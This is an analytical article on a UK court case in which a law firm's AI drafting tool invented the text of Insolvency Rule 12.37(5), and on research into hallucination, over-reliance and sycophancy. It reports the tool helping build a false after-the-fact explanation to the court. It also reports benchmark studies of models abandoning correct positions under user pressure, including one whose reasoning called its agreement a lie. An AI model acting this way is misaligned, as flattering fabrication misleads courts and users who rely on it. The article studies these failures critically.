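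Supplying the legal text doesn't prevent every error. The commercial models in that test were given the right sections and still reached the court's verdict in only 72% to 92% of their answers. Das and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 8% to 48% of answers from systems that had retrieved legal text, depending on the system and the body of law. Usually there was just one such claim in an answer, which is perhaps the easiest kind to miss. Their models, which included GPT-4 and GPT-5, are no longer the newest. The Pinsent Masons tool had the real Rule 12.37 in the conversation when it drafted, at the junior solicitor's request, a false account of why the firm had cited paragraph (5).

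### How often legal AI tools get the law wrong

The best-known hallucination rates for legal questions come from two Stanford studies of 2024. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites the first, in which Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general chatbots about American federal court cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. In the second, which Demir summarises, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal sources. These tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some vendors had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

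Both sets of figures are now out of date, and no single rate can replace them. The best current models have almost stopped inventing provisions outright. In the test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law from memory and made up none. Claude Fable 5.2 made up one of 4,940. The open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited. A firm's risk therefore depends greatly on which model its software uses, and that fact is missing from the public record in this case.

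These counts would also have missed the Pinsent Masons error, because the researchers checked only whether each cited section existed, and Rule 12.37(5) does exist. The London results from Curran and colleagues are more relevant, because the lawyers in that study compared contents as well as numbers, but the models tested are now two years old. It remains unclear how often a current model would attribute false wording to a real English rule.

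The trend seems less encouraging for citations of court decisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent fall in hallucinated citations, according to Demir. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. This may have changed since OpenAI moved on to its GPT-6 models. In the Japanese study, models were wrong about precedents 67% of the time, compared with 15% for legislation.

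Specialist legal products have made mistakes about legislation too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that survey the laws of all 50 American states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's AI tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped to develop, scored 83%.

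The comparison is a little unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut down the background they gave it. The answer key, compiled by government lawyers, also had gaps. Correcting it raised STARA's score to 92%, but the team made those corrections only where STARA and the key disagreed. Even so, 58% would be a good result only if the key contained a great many errors.

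A second AI system can check the first one's citations, but results so far are mixed. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 short extracts from legal briefs and tested whether five models could find them. GPT-5, taking about 15 steps per extract, caught 84% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 55%. This implies that roughly three in five of its alarms were false.

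## Why nobody checked the rule before the first letter was sent

Anyone could have caught the invented rule by checking the Insolvency Rules, which are free to read on legislation.gov.uk. The real Rule 12.37(5) is a single sentence. Three solicitors handled the false quotation between 20 and 30 March. Neither supervisor looked up the rule, and it appears that the junior solicitor didn't either, although the AI tool's replies had recommended checking it at least five times before the letter was sent.

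### The tool's advice to check

The first recommendation to check the rule came on 20 March, directly below the invented text. The tool wrote that it was "not fully confident" of the exact wording and that the solicitor should verify it on legislation.gov.uk before relying on it in court.

The other four came within about 15 minutes on 30 March. When the junior solicitor asked for the text again, the reply described the rule as the "central plank" of the firm's argument and included a suggestion to attach a copy for the judge. The reply after the failed search listed legislation.gov.uk again and the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, with an offer to put the verified wording into the letter. The reply about where the quotation came from repeated the advice, as did the last reply, which added that the check would take only a few minutes.

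Mullen could not understand why the junior solicitor had ignored all this. The replies were clear about what to do, but much less clear about what might be wrong. The first presented the substance of the rule as settled and only its exact wording as uncertain. The second gave possible amendments as the reason for checking, though it also suggested confirming that the rule applied to liquidations. The third repeated that the quotation matched the tool's general knowledge. Someone reading quickly could have concluded that the worst likely outcome was a misplaced word. None of the five mentioned that paragraph (5) might be about something else entirely.

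The tool had also described section 173 incorrectly, an error that would have been even easier to catch. Mullen thought that reading the real section would have shown that the tool was unreliable before the invented rule went any further.

### The email to the senior associate

The junior solicitor emailed the senior associate the same day. The solicitor said they found the court's query strange, because the precedents they had used covered both administrations and liquidations, and they thought the answer was Rule 12.37. They then set out the invented rule in bold and in quotation marks, without mentioning the AI tool or its caveat about the wording.

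That email made a chatbot's answer look like a colleague's research. It also said that the firm had "included this provision" in its application, which suggested that the rule was already on the court's file, but the application cited only Rule 12.37 in general.

The senior associate had already searched the Act for such a power and found nothing. The invented rule was supposedly in the Rules, so it didn't contradict anything she remembered. She thought the junior solicitor had succeeded where she had not. Without looking it up herself, she asked them to draft a letter around "the Rule you've found".

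### The afternoon of 30 March

The junior solicitor had the AI tool draft the letter after returning from holiday. What followed took less than three hours.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | The junior solicitor sends both supervisors the draft letter and a draft email to the client. |
| 1.10pm | The partner replies that the documents look "good to go". |
| 2.00pm | The senior associate approves the client email and says she is still checking the letter. |
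| 2.10pm | She confirms that the letter is "fine". |
| 2.27pm | The junior solicitor asks the tool what exactly Rule 12.37(5) says. |
| 2.42pm | The tool's last reply recommends checking the official text. |
| 2.51pm | The junior solicitor sends the letter to the court. |

The partner told the court that he had taken the quotation at face value and should have checked it. The senior associate said she had given the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already been through it. So her approval depended on his, and his depended on the junior solicitor having read the rule. Nobody at the firm checked the rule, which was the letter's only authority. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes the affair as a chain of delegation that ended with an AI system.

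The order of events made things worse, because the junior solicitor's renewed questions began 17 minutes after the senior associate approved the letter, when nobody else was due to look at it again. By 2.42pm the junior solicitor knew that the search had failed and had told the tool that the quotation was more of a paraphrase. Either fact would have worried a supervisor, but on the evidence neither supervisor heard about them.

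It is hard to see why the letter had to go at 2.51pm. The judge assumed that all three lawyers were under pressure at times, but he mentioned no deadline that afternoon, and the court had already waited ten days.

### Why deleting the quotation marks changed nothing

The tool's last reply strongly recommended that the junior solicitor check the rule and quote it properly. The alternative was to remove the quotation marks and rewrite the passage as a paraphrase. The solicitor seems to have removed the marks but left the wording unchanged.

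The passage still looked like a quotation. The letter introduced it with "which provides as follows" and a colon, set it apart from the rest of the text and printed it in italics. The letter also kept the phrase "an order made under this rule", which makes sense only inside the rule itself, although the tool's sample paraphrase had changed "this rule" to "that rule".

A proper paraphrase would have been no better, because the rule was invented and the court would still have read that Rule 12.37(5) gave it a power to order release. The tool's second option was therefore bad advice, and it let a hurried user deal with the warning without looking up the rule. Following it also meant that the letter the court received differed slightly from the one the supervisors had approved. The senior associate said in evidence that she hadn't known about the change.

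### The firm's AI policy

The relevant clauses of Pinsent Masons' written AI policy were sensible. Clause 5.1.1 warned that outputs "may be inaccurate, biased or violate firm policies", and clause 5.2.4 required humans to supervise AI systems. Clause 7.1 described hallucinations as believable output that might be entirely fabricated. It made users responsible for work they produced with AI, required them to fact-check all of it, and referred them to the firm's training material for guidance.

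Clause 7.2 required an appropriately qualified person to check AI-assisted client work "in the usual way", under the firm's ordinary supervision policy. This is reasonable if the supervisor knows that AI was involved, but none of the clauses Mullen quoted required the user to disclose it. Mullen thought that someone should have made clear to the junior solicitor that disclosure was necessary, if nobody had. Supervisors also usually place a good deal of trust in a qualified colleague's work when they check it.

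The senior associate told the court that at the time she did not know about AI hallucinations. She was therefore supervising an occasional AI user without having heard of the technology's best-known fault. The policy explained the fault, but evidently it had not reached her, or had not stuck. (She has since begun a course on AI.)

Lawyers in the first American cases often gave similar evidence. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that they told courts they were "unaware" that AI could fabricate information, or that they had mistaken a chatbot for a legal database. The paper argues that professional guidance since 2024 has substantially weakened that defence. Mullen likewise thought that all three lawyers should have known the dangers. His reasoning is hard to fault for 2026, but the firm's problem was what the senior associate actually knew.

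### Whether people check what AI tells them

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always", and 24% said they rarely or never did. Common reasons for not checking were that people trusted the AI or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it.

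The more worrying group is the 11% who check when something looks suspicious. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study based on users' own accounts, found that about half of its participants also checked selectively, some of them relying on a gut feeling that an answer was strange. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the errors are hard to see. The invented rule was hard to spot because it had the right number, the right style and the answer everyone wanted.

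Experiments give a bleaker picture than surveys because they record what people do. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer without much thought "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 people in total, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw told Scientific American, in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that immediate feedback and cash rewards for right answers reduced this deference but did not end it.

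These were puzzles with little at stake, so the percentages are not a precise guide to how solicitors behave when writing to a court. The finding on effort probably applies better to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

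The junior solicitor kept returning to the quotation rather than simply accepting it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on this subject, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it against another source, and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and still rely on it. The questions at 2.27pm and afterwards suggest doubt, but the junior solicitor put them to the tool that had produced the quotation.

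Liu, Zhou and others observed this pattern in an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues summarise. The researchers planted false information in a chatbot, and 77 people used it for quizzes, article summaries and travel plans. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and consult it repeatedly, and they accepted false statements even after hesitating.

Checking the source usually keeps people from accepting a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) counted 30 occasions on which participants checked the sources behind a ChatGPT answer, and they still agreed with a wrong answer on only four of them. A check would surely have been even more likely to catch the error in *Cork*, because the source was one sentence long and about a different subject.

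### Whether warnings change behaviour

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings about AI errors have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. These warnings are also among the easiest remedies for an organisation to add, which may explain why they are popular.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports one of the cleaner tests of whether such warnings make people rely less on ChatGPT's advice. In the study, 186 medical students read three ambiguous cases, chose between two diagnoses for each, and then saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that favoured the other one. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. But they gave the advice little weight to begin with, which left little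 trust for a warning to reduce, so the result may not apply to someone who already believes the AI.

Other experiments found too much trust and still got little from warnings or instruction:

- Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had secondary-school pupils solve maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of them wrong. Some pupils first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not reduce the problem.
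- In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, two experiments with 1,223 people in all, a simple disclaimer had no effect. A fuller forewarning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly weaken the influence of the misleading article they then read.
- Bo, Wan and Anderson, whose 2025 experiment Blanchard and colleagues describe, gave 400 people AI advice on number estimates and on logic questions from the American law school entrance test. A standing disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, but generally people got no better at telling good advice from bad.

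AI errors can mislead even professionals who have had training on AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

More specific warnings seem to work better. In a Boston University experiment reported by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warned students checked source summaries significantly more often, but they did not check the maths significantly more. Some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline.

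This research makes it easier to excuse ignoring the firm's policy than ignoring the tool's warnings. A policy clause is a general warning that someone reads once, if at all. The tool's replies concerned one named rule in one letter and told the reader which website to open. Few of the warnings in these experiments were nearly as specific, and none of the studies tested the effect of giving a user five in a row. Repetition may have made the tool's warnings easier to skip, especially as each came at the end of an otherwise helpful answer, but this is a guess.

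People may learn to check citations more from encountering fabricated ones than from being warned about them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The cause could run the other way, since students who check more will find more fabrications. In either case, lawyers are poorly prepared to suspect an invented rule if they have never knowingly seen one.

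### How lawyers in training perform with AI

The junior solicitor was not necessarily foolish to use AI. In Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. LawNext's account of the 2025 version of the study, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), reports that 127 students took part. It also reports that the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, and that the gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism.

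Good organisation reassures a reviewer, so a well-organised draft will get through a cursory reading more easily than a clumsy one with the same mistake. The students' work contained three hallucinations with the source-retrieving tool and 11 with o1-preview, though both tools are now about two years old.

A second trial from the same law school examined how AI revision affects work a person has already done. In the trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 students summarised legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Students who used AI for the summaries did 50% to 70% better on them, and they kept an advantage when they had to write the analysis without AI. Everyone used AI to revise the memo. This often improved weak memos but made some strong ones worse, apparently because the students let the AI's revisions replace their own judgement.

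Law students can benefit from AI when they can judge its output. On 20 March, the junior solicitor could have judged the tool's answer only by reading the law. The supervisors reviewed a colleague's letter without knowing that AI had written the crucial passage, and no experiment described here tested that situation.

### Individual carelessness or a weak system of review

The case for blaming individuals is strong. The judge had asked one narrow question and had already said he could see no express power in the Act. The firm's answer depended on one short provision, which anyone could read for free. The junior solicitor ignored repeated advice to read it and kept the tool's caveats from the supervisors. Both supervisors accepted that they should have checked. Mullen held that pressure of work was no excuse. On this view AI is almost irrelevant, because a solicitor who quotes legislation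 to a court without opening it is careless wherever the quotation came from. Menzies (2026), in *AI in practice*, written for the accountancy body ICAS, draws a similar lesson for other professions, that technology can support the work but the professional is still responsible for its accuracy.

The argument in the supervisors' defence is that, until recently, an exact quotation was good evidence that someone had the source open. A junior lawyer working from books may misread a rule, miss an amendment or cite the wrong paragraph, and reviewers learn to look for such mistakes. Junior lawyers do not normally invent a whole paragraph of legislation, with lettered items, by accident. A language model can produce such a quotation without the source, and it looks the same on the page as a real one. Mullen accepted part of this argument. He thought the supervisors might have expected a qualified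 solicitor to present text as a quotation only after finding it in an authoritative source.

Patrick Herald argues this more broadly in Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026). He blames training and professional culture, and describes an English case from April 2026 in which errors passed through a similar chain of people. A paralegal researched with AI, a consultant solicitor signed a statement without checking the documents behind it, and a director filed an argument that she said she had not reviewed. The other side's lawyer found the errors. Herald works for a company that sells software to law firms, so he has an interest in presenting the problem as one of systems, but the pattern he describes is real. Liu and colleagues add that filings with fabricated citations have increased each year despite court sanctions. This suggests punishing individuals isn't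 enough, although the number could be rising simply because more people are using AI.

IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* covers a consultancy's report which warns that dependence on AI is impairing judgement, particularly among junior lawyers. The report is based on interviews with 16 leaders of commercial law firms, whose opinions are weak evidence for that claim. In *Cork v Smith*, the two experienced lawyers also accepted the AI tool's answer, although they had never used the tool.

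On the present evidence, carelessness better explains why the junior solicitor did not check the rule. Only they knew that a machine had written the text, and only they received its warnings. A better system might have stopped the letter, but it could hardly have given them more warning.

For the supervisors, the system argument explains why the quotation aroused no suspicion, but not why nobody opened the rule. A supervisor would need to do that to catch ordinary human slips too, such as a wrong paragraph number or an outdated version, and it would have exposed the invented rule even if the supervisor had never heard of hallucinations. Supervisors cannot repeat all their juniors' research, or there would be no point in delegating it. That is a fair reason not to check every reference in a long document with dozens of them, but this letter had only one that mattered.

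The firm's main weakness was probably older than AI. Several people could approve a quotation, but nobody had the job of comparing it with the source. In New Law Journal's *AI shortcuts leave lawyers facing courtroom fallout*, the barrister Charanjit Singh calls for human verification to be "auditable", which would require a record that somebody had done it. Labelling the text as AI-generated would also have helped. Mullen thought the letter would probably not have gone out as it did if the junior solicitor had told the supervisors why the quotation marks were being removed.

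The tool's reply to the 2.27pm question suggested attaching the rule to the letter, which would have been the easiest safeguard. Anyone who fetched a copy would have found a sentence about who may apply for a block transfer order.

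## How the second letter came to give a false explanation

On 14 April, the court office emailed Pinsent Masons to ask where the words in the first letter came from and why the firm had claimed an express power that the rule didn't contain. On the evidence Mullen later saw, the AI tool had made up the words and nobody had checked them. But in the second letter, the firm called them a summary of several real provisions. The junior solicitor developed that explanation with the tool over several drafts, and the senior associate unwittingly supplied its central phrase.

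### The drafts of 14 April

That afternoon, the junior solicitor asked the tool for help with a reply. The tool first attributed the error to a wrong paragraph number. After the junior solicitor pasted in the real Rule 12.37, it said that the error was more serious and that the "honest response" was to admit it and withdraw the claim, which its next draft did. The draft relied instead on the general words of Rule 12.37(1)(e) for the power to release Smith, with the alternative of asking for release in the administrations only. The tool also suggested asking a barrister whether the court had the power at all.

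This would have been a decent letter if the junior solicitor had added a sentence about AI. The court had also asked why the firm made the claim, and nothing in Mullen's account of the draft suggests that it mentioned AI.

The junior solicitor wrote that "we dont want to mislead" and asked the tool to turn the wording of sub-paragraph (e) into a request for the court's discretion. The new draft contained an "unreserved apology". The junior solicitor replied, "I don't think we should apologise – no", and the tool removed the apology. This surprised Mullen, who thought it raised questions about the junior solicitor's judgement.

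In the next request, which did more damage, the junior solicitor asked the tool to "build in why we referenced this provision" and suggested that the reason was its mention of replacement office-holders, who could include a liquidator. The firm had actually cited Rule 12.37(5) because the tool had attributed an invented power to it. The tool began its reply with "Good point" and generated a paragraph about why the firm had considered the rule relevant. According to this draft, the firm had got the rule's wording wrong but had been right about its relevance. Mullen found this account untrue on the evidence he had, because nobody had considered the rule in that way when the firm wrote the first letter.

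### The senior associate's "X Y and Z"

The senior associate was discussing the reply with the junior solicitor on Teams around the same time. She asked where the disputed wording came from and said that if it was a summary, the letter needed to explain that. The junior solicitor answered, "yeah it is – that's why I didn't ' ' it", meaning they had left off the quotation marks.

That was true of the letter the court received, but not of the email and the draft that the senior associate had seen in March. Her question had also suggested an answer, which was easy to agree with. If she had asked only where the words came from, the junior solicitor would have had to name a source.

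She then wrote that the letter should describe the wording as a "summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z", and that the firm should apologise for the confusion. She seems to have expected the junior solicitor to fill in X, Y and Z from their research. The junior solicitor copied her message word for word into the chat and told the tool to add it. This brought back the apology they had rejected earlier and left the tool to work out what X, Y and Z were.

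In another message, she said they had to be careful and answer the judge's questions, "not just gloss around them", and give all the relevant paragraph numbers, even if that made the letter quite long. The junior solicitor pasted this into the tool too, and asked if there was anything relevant it could "draw on". This request for more detail led to a longer and more detailed false explanation. The tool had generated the invented rule more than three weeks before the junior solicitor gave it the provisions that the rule supposedly summarised.

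The senior associate approved the final version, and nobody sent it to the partner. She told the court that she had checked the provisions the letter mentioned, which nobody seems to have done for the first letter. But her check couldn't explain how the firm had come to misquote a provision, which was what the court wanted to know. She was "confused" about why Rule 12.37(5) was there. At the time she regarded the matter as a misunderstanding and concentrated on giving the court an "urgent, factual explanation". She later accepted that she should have stood back, asked the junior solicitor what had happened and escalated the matter. Mullen thought the court's email should have alerted her to the risk that AI had invented the rule.

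### Where the tool corrected the junior solicitor and where it complied

The tool disagreed with the junior solicitor most clearly over the word "quoted". The solicitor wanted it removed from the draft because "we didnt present it as a quotation". The tool replied that "provides as follows" presented the words as the text of the rule, with or without inverted commas, and that this was what the court was objecting to.

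An earlier draft had come with a list of points to review before sending. The list described the account of how the wording arose as the most important section, and included advice that the firm check it against the "internal drafting process" and change it if the two didn't match. Following this advice would have exposed the problem.

In both cases, the tool still produced text that suited the junior solicitor. After the disagreement about "quoted", its next draft included a correction, which acknowledged that the phrase "had the effect" of presenting the wording as the rule. But the draft also included the claim that the phrase "was not intended as a direct quotation", which was false on the evidence. The firm sent both statements to the court. Similarly, the advice about the drafting process came with a draft that already contained the false account, and the advice went no further than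 the chat.

### The explanation compared with the first letter

Mullen rejected the explanation by comparing the two letters, before he had seen any of the chats. The first letter named Rule 12.37(5) in a heading as the source of the power and, even without the quotation marks, presented the passage as the rule's own text. A lawyer summarising several provisions would have had no reason to do either, and Mullen found the explanation "impossible to accept".

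The three provisions named in the second letter can't be combined to produce the invented rule either, because none of them mentions release or the handling of ongoing proceedings, the two items on that rule's list. Rule 12.37(1)(e), on "necessary or expedient" orders, is general enough to be relevant. Rule 12.37(3) lists powers to appoint a replacement, which the firm said had informed its view of how broad the court's powers were. Rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply, and Mullen called the attempt to connect it with release "not credible".

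After reading the transcripts, Mullen concluded that the second letter was "a construction, after the event" rather than mainly a hallucination, although it had hallucinated elements. This kind of falsehood is harder to expose than an invented rule. David Howorth of Avvoka, quoted in the Law Gazette, called hallucinations in court the most obvious kind of AI error, because a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't". Anyone could look up Rule 12.37(5), but only people at the firm could find out how the quotation had got into the letter.

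### Two readings of the junior solicitor's conduct

Mullen considered whether the junior solicitor was creating "a cover story" or trying to recover the tool's reasoning without realising that there had never been any.

There is a good deal of evidence that the explanation was a cover story. By the time the junior solicitor asked for a reason for citing Rule 12.37(5), both the court and the tool had told them that the quoted words were not in the rule. They proposed a reason themselves, whereas someone who wanted the truth might have asked an open question. They rejected an apology and tried to remove the admission that the firm had quoted anything. They also went ahead with the letter after the tool had advised them to check that the letter's account was accurate.

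On the more innocent reading, the junior solicitor believed the tool had derived the wording from real provisions, and wanted to know which ones. Mullen thought their inexperience and their failure to check the tool's answers made this possible. He gave some weight to the remark about not wanting to mislead. He also noted that they had pasted in the senior associate's messages apparently without thinking about them, which looked more like carelessness than a plan. The most conscientious words in the chat, about not glossing over the judge's questions, were the senior associate's, so they are little evidence of the junior solicitor's intentions.

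The timing gives the innocent reading some further support. The junior solicitor first called the wording "a paraphrase from other provisions" on 30 March, before the court had made any complaint, and the tool based its advice on that description. The tool had also just told them, wrongly, that the quotation came from their own message, so they might well have been confused about where the words came from. Near the end of the later drafting, they asked the tool whether the draft order mentioned ongoing proceedings, the second item in the invented rule. This would be a slightly odd check if they knew that the whole text was fictitious, though they may have been looking for something to support their explanation.

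Even a sincere question would not have produced a reliable answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanation of its own mistake may be coherent but misleading. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations to confabulation, in which people with certain brain injuries give false reasons for their behaviour and believe them. Healthy people do something similar. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people gave plausible but made-up reasons for preferring one item over another.

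So a false explanation isn't proof of a lie. But the comparison only partly helps the junior solicitor, who had more than memory to rely on. The firm's chat records showed the solicitor asking for the exact words of the rule and receiving the invented text.

Mullen wrote that the letters "may well have resulted from a serious lack of care and of judgment" and not from dishonesty. The partner had a similar view and described an "over enthusiastic use of a new technological tool". But Mullen did not decide whether the junior solicitor had honestly believed what was in each letter. He left that for the SRA to explore and took contempt proceedings no further.

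His leaning seems reasonable on the chats alone, but the Teams exchange is harder to explain as confusion. The senior associate asked directly where the wording came from, and the reply, as quoted in the judgment, did not mention the AI tool. Even someone who believed the tool had summarised real provisions would have known they had used it.

### Sycophancy in language models

The tool's behaviour resembles sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early research in which models matched users' opinions, deferred to their factual claims and copied their mistakes. The usual explanation, as with leading questions, is that developers train models on human ratings, which favour agreement.

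*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes a different account. A useful model has to revise its answers in response to new information during a conversation. The paper found that models do this with information from outside sources as well as from users, and that they defer to users even when no approval is at stake. On this view, sycophancy occurs when a model gives a user's bare assertion more weight than the evidence for it deserves. The same internal components support both kinds of revision, so training a model to defer less could also make it worse at accepting valid corrections.

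The drafting of the second letter may contain an example of each. When the junior solicitor pasted in Rule 12.37, the tool correctly dropped its claim about an express power. When the solicitor suggested that the rule was relevant because it mentioned office-holders, the tool adopted the idea with no evidence that anyone had thought so in March.

### How often models give way

Two studies from September 2026 measured sycophancy over longer conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation at Pinsent Masons because it mainly scores text that a user could send or act on, such as an email. A simulated user sent five messages to each of eight models, pressing for a favourable answer. A conversation failed if the model gave the user a usable sentence that favoured them more than the evidence allowed, for example by giving undeserved praise or concealing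 a fact.

Failure rates on the 390 sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed 27% and Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49%. The most common fault was abandoning a sound position under pressure without new evidence, and 94% of the failures that the scoring identified came after the model's first reply. No model failed the test of changing its position when the user supplied good evidence. Under the scoring rules, a caveat or an honest alternative elsewhere doesn't cancel a misleading sentence in the draft. The second letter would probably have failed by that standard, despite the tool's good advice in the chat.

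These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had already failed. Another AI model did the scoring, although it agreed reasonably well with human raters.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long models keep rejecting a false belief when a user argues for it. The simulated user argued confidently for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up endorsing the false belief as a general truth. Each model faced 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype.

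| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include a few cases, between 2% and 8%, in which even the model's first reply did not give the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have favoured it. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes, but do not similarly train them to defend a correct fact against a persistent user.

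Some of the models in that study write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could check whether the reasoning still contained the correct position when a model gave way. It usually did, appearing in 50% to 83% of the cases examined from the false-fact conversations, depending on the model. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply contained no such note.

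Tang and colleagues conclude that such models choose to please the user. That goes a little beyond the evidence. The written reasoning shows that the correct answer was available but not why the model gave a different one, so Shapira and colleagues' explanation could also fit.

The junior solicitor applied much less pressure than these simulated users and mostly gave instructions, but a model can go wrong by following instructions even when the user doesn't argue. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs were related. The models complied with up to 100% of the requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognise that a request made no sense. They did better when prompts allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts. Further training also helped.

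*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in legal work. It had 26 models interview simulated clients and then write a legal memo, using 461 cases based on real Chinese and American court decisions. Models often accepted a client's unverified version of events and built a favourable legal analysis on it. They also missed many of the inquiries that legal experts thought necessary. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 58% of them, and 22 of the 26 covered less than 40%. In the published extracts from the Pinsent Masons chats, the tool advised the firm to check its account of the drafting but never asked what had happened.

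### What the transcript can show about sycophancy

Courts rarely see a lawyer's conversations with an AI tool, as the Law Gazette pointed out, but even these chats are only limited evidence that sycophancy was the cause.

A drafting tool is supposed to write what the user asks for, and whether to apologise was the firm's decision, so removing the apology was not sycophantic. It is debatable whether the sentence about what the firm had "intended" was sycophantic, because a user is normally a better source on their own intentions than a model is. The tool might have had evidence against that sentence if the conversation still included the junior solicitor's request of 20 March for the exact wording, but it is uncertain whether it did.

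The "Good point" reply is the best candidate for an answer shaped by a tendency to agree with the user. The real rule was already in the conversation and the tool had advised withdrawing the claim. All that had changed was that the junior solicitor wanted a justification. But a model with no special tendency to agree might have written much the same paragraph, because the request assumed that a reason existed. A proper test would repeat the conversation many times, sometimes with the junior solicitor's suggestion and sometimes with a neutral question about why the letter cited Rule 12.37(5), and compare the answers.

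Outsiders can't run that test without knowing which model the firm used and what standing instructions it had. The instructions could matter a great deal. When Pulipaka and colleagues told their eight models to put accuracy first, failure rates fell to between 1% and 22%. The models also became colder towards users who had shared something personal, but that would matter little in a tool that drafts letters to a court.

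## How the court found the error and chose its response

The first letter surprised Mullen when he read it after the Easter vacation. He looked at the block transfer rules from time to time and had never noticed one that settled whether the court can release a liquidator.

He looked up Rule 12.37(5) on legislation.gov.uk and in a practitioners' textbook, and found the sentence about who may apply. He then read the other rules in the chapter in case the firm had given the wrong paragraph number, and searched the whole of the Rules for phrases from the quotation, but found none. He first thought that an AI tool had hallucinated the text during the firm's research.

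He did not mention his suspicion in the court office's email of 14 April, which asked only where the words came from and why the firm had claimed the power. Pinsent Masons therefore had a chance to disclose the use of AI before anyone asked about it.

### The order of 16 April

The second letter astonished Mullen, and this time he asked about AI directly. His order required "the writer" of the two letters to file a witness statement by 4pm on 30 April, explaining:

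- why the first letter set out the text of a rule that does not exist;
- whether AI had generated that text, or any document in the application;
- why the second letter said what it did, if the true explanation was different.

The partner responsible for the case had to confirm the same matters as far as he knew about them. Both witnesses also had to come to court and confirm their statements. Mullen wanted to know whether anyone had intended to mislead him and whether he could still trust the evidence supporting the application.

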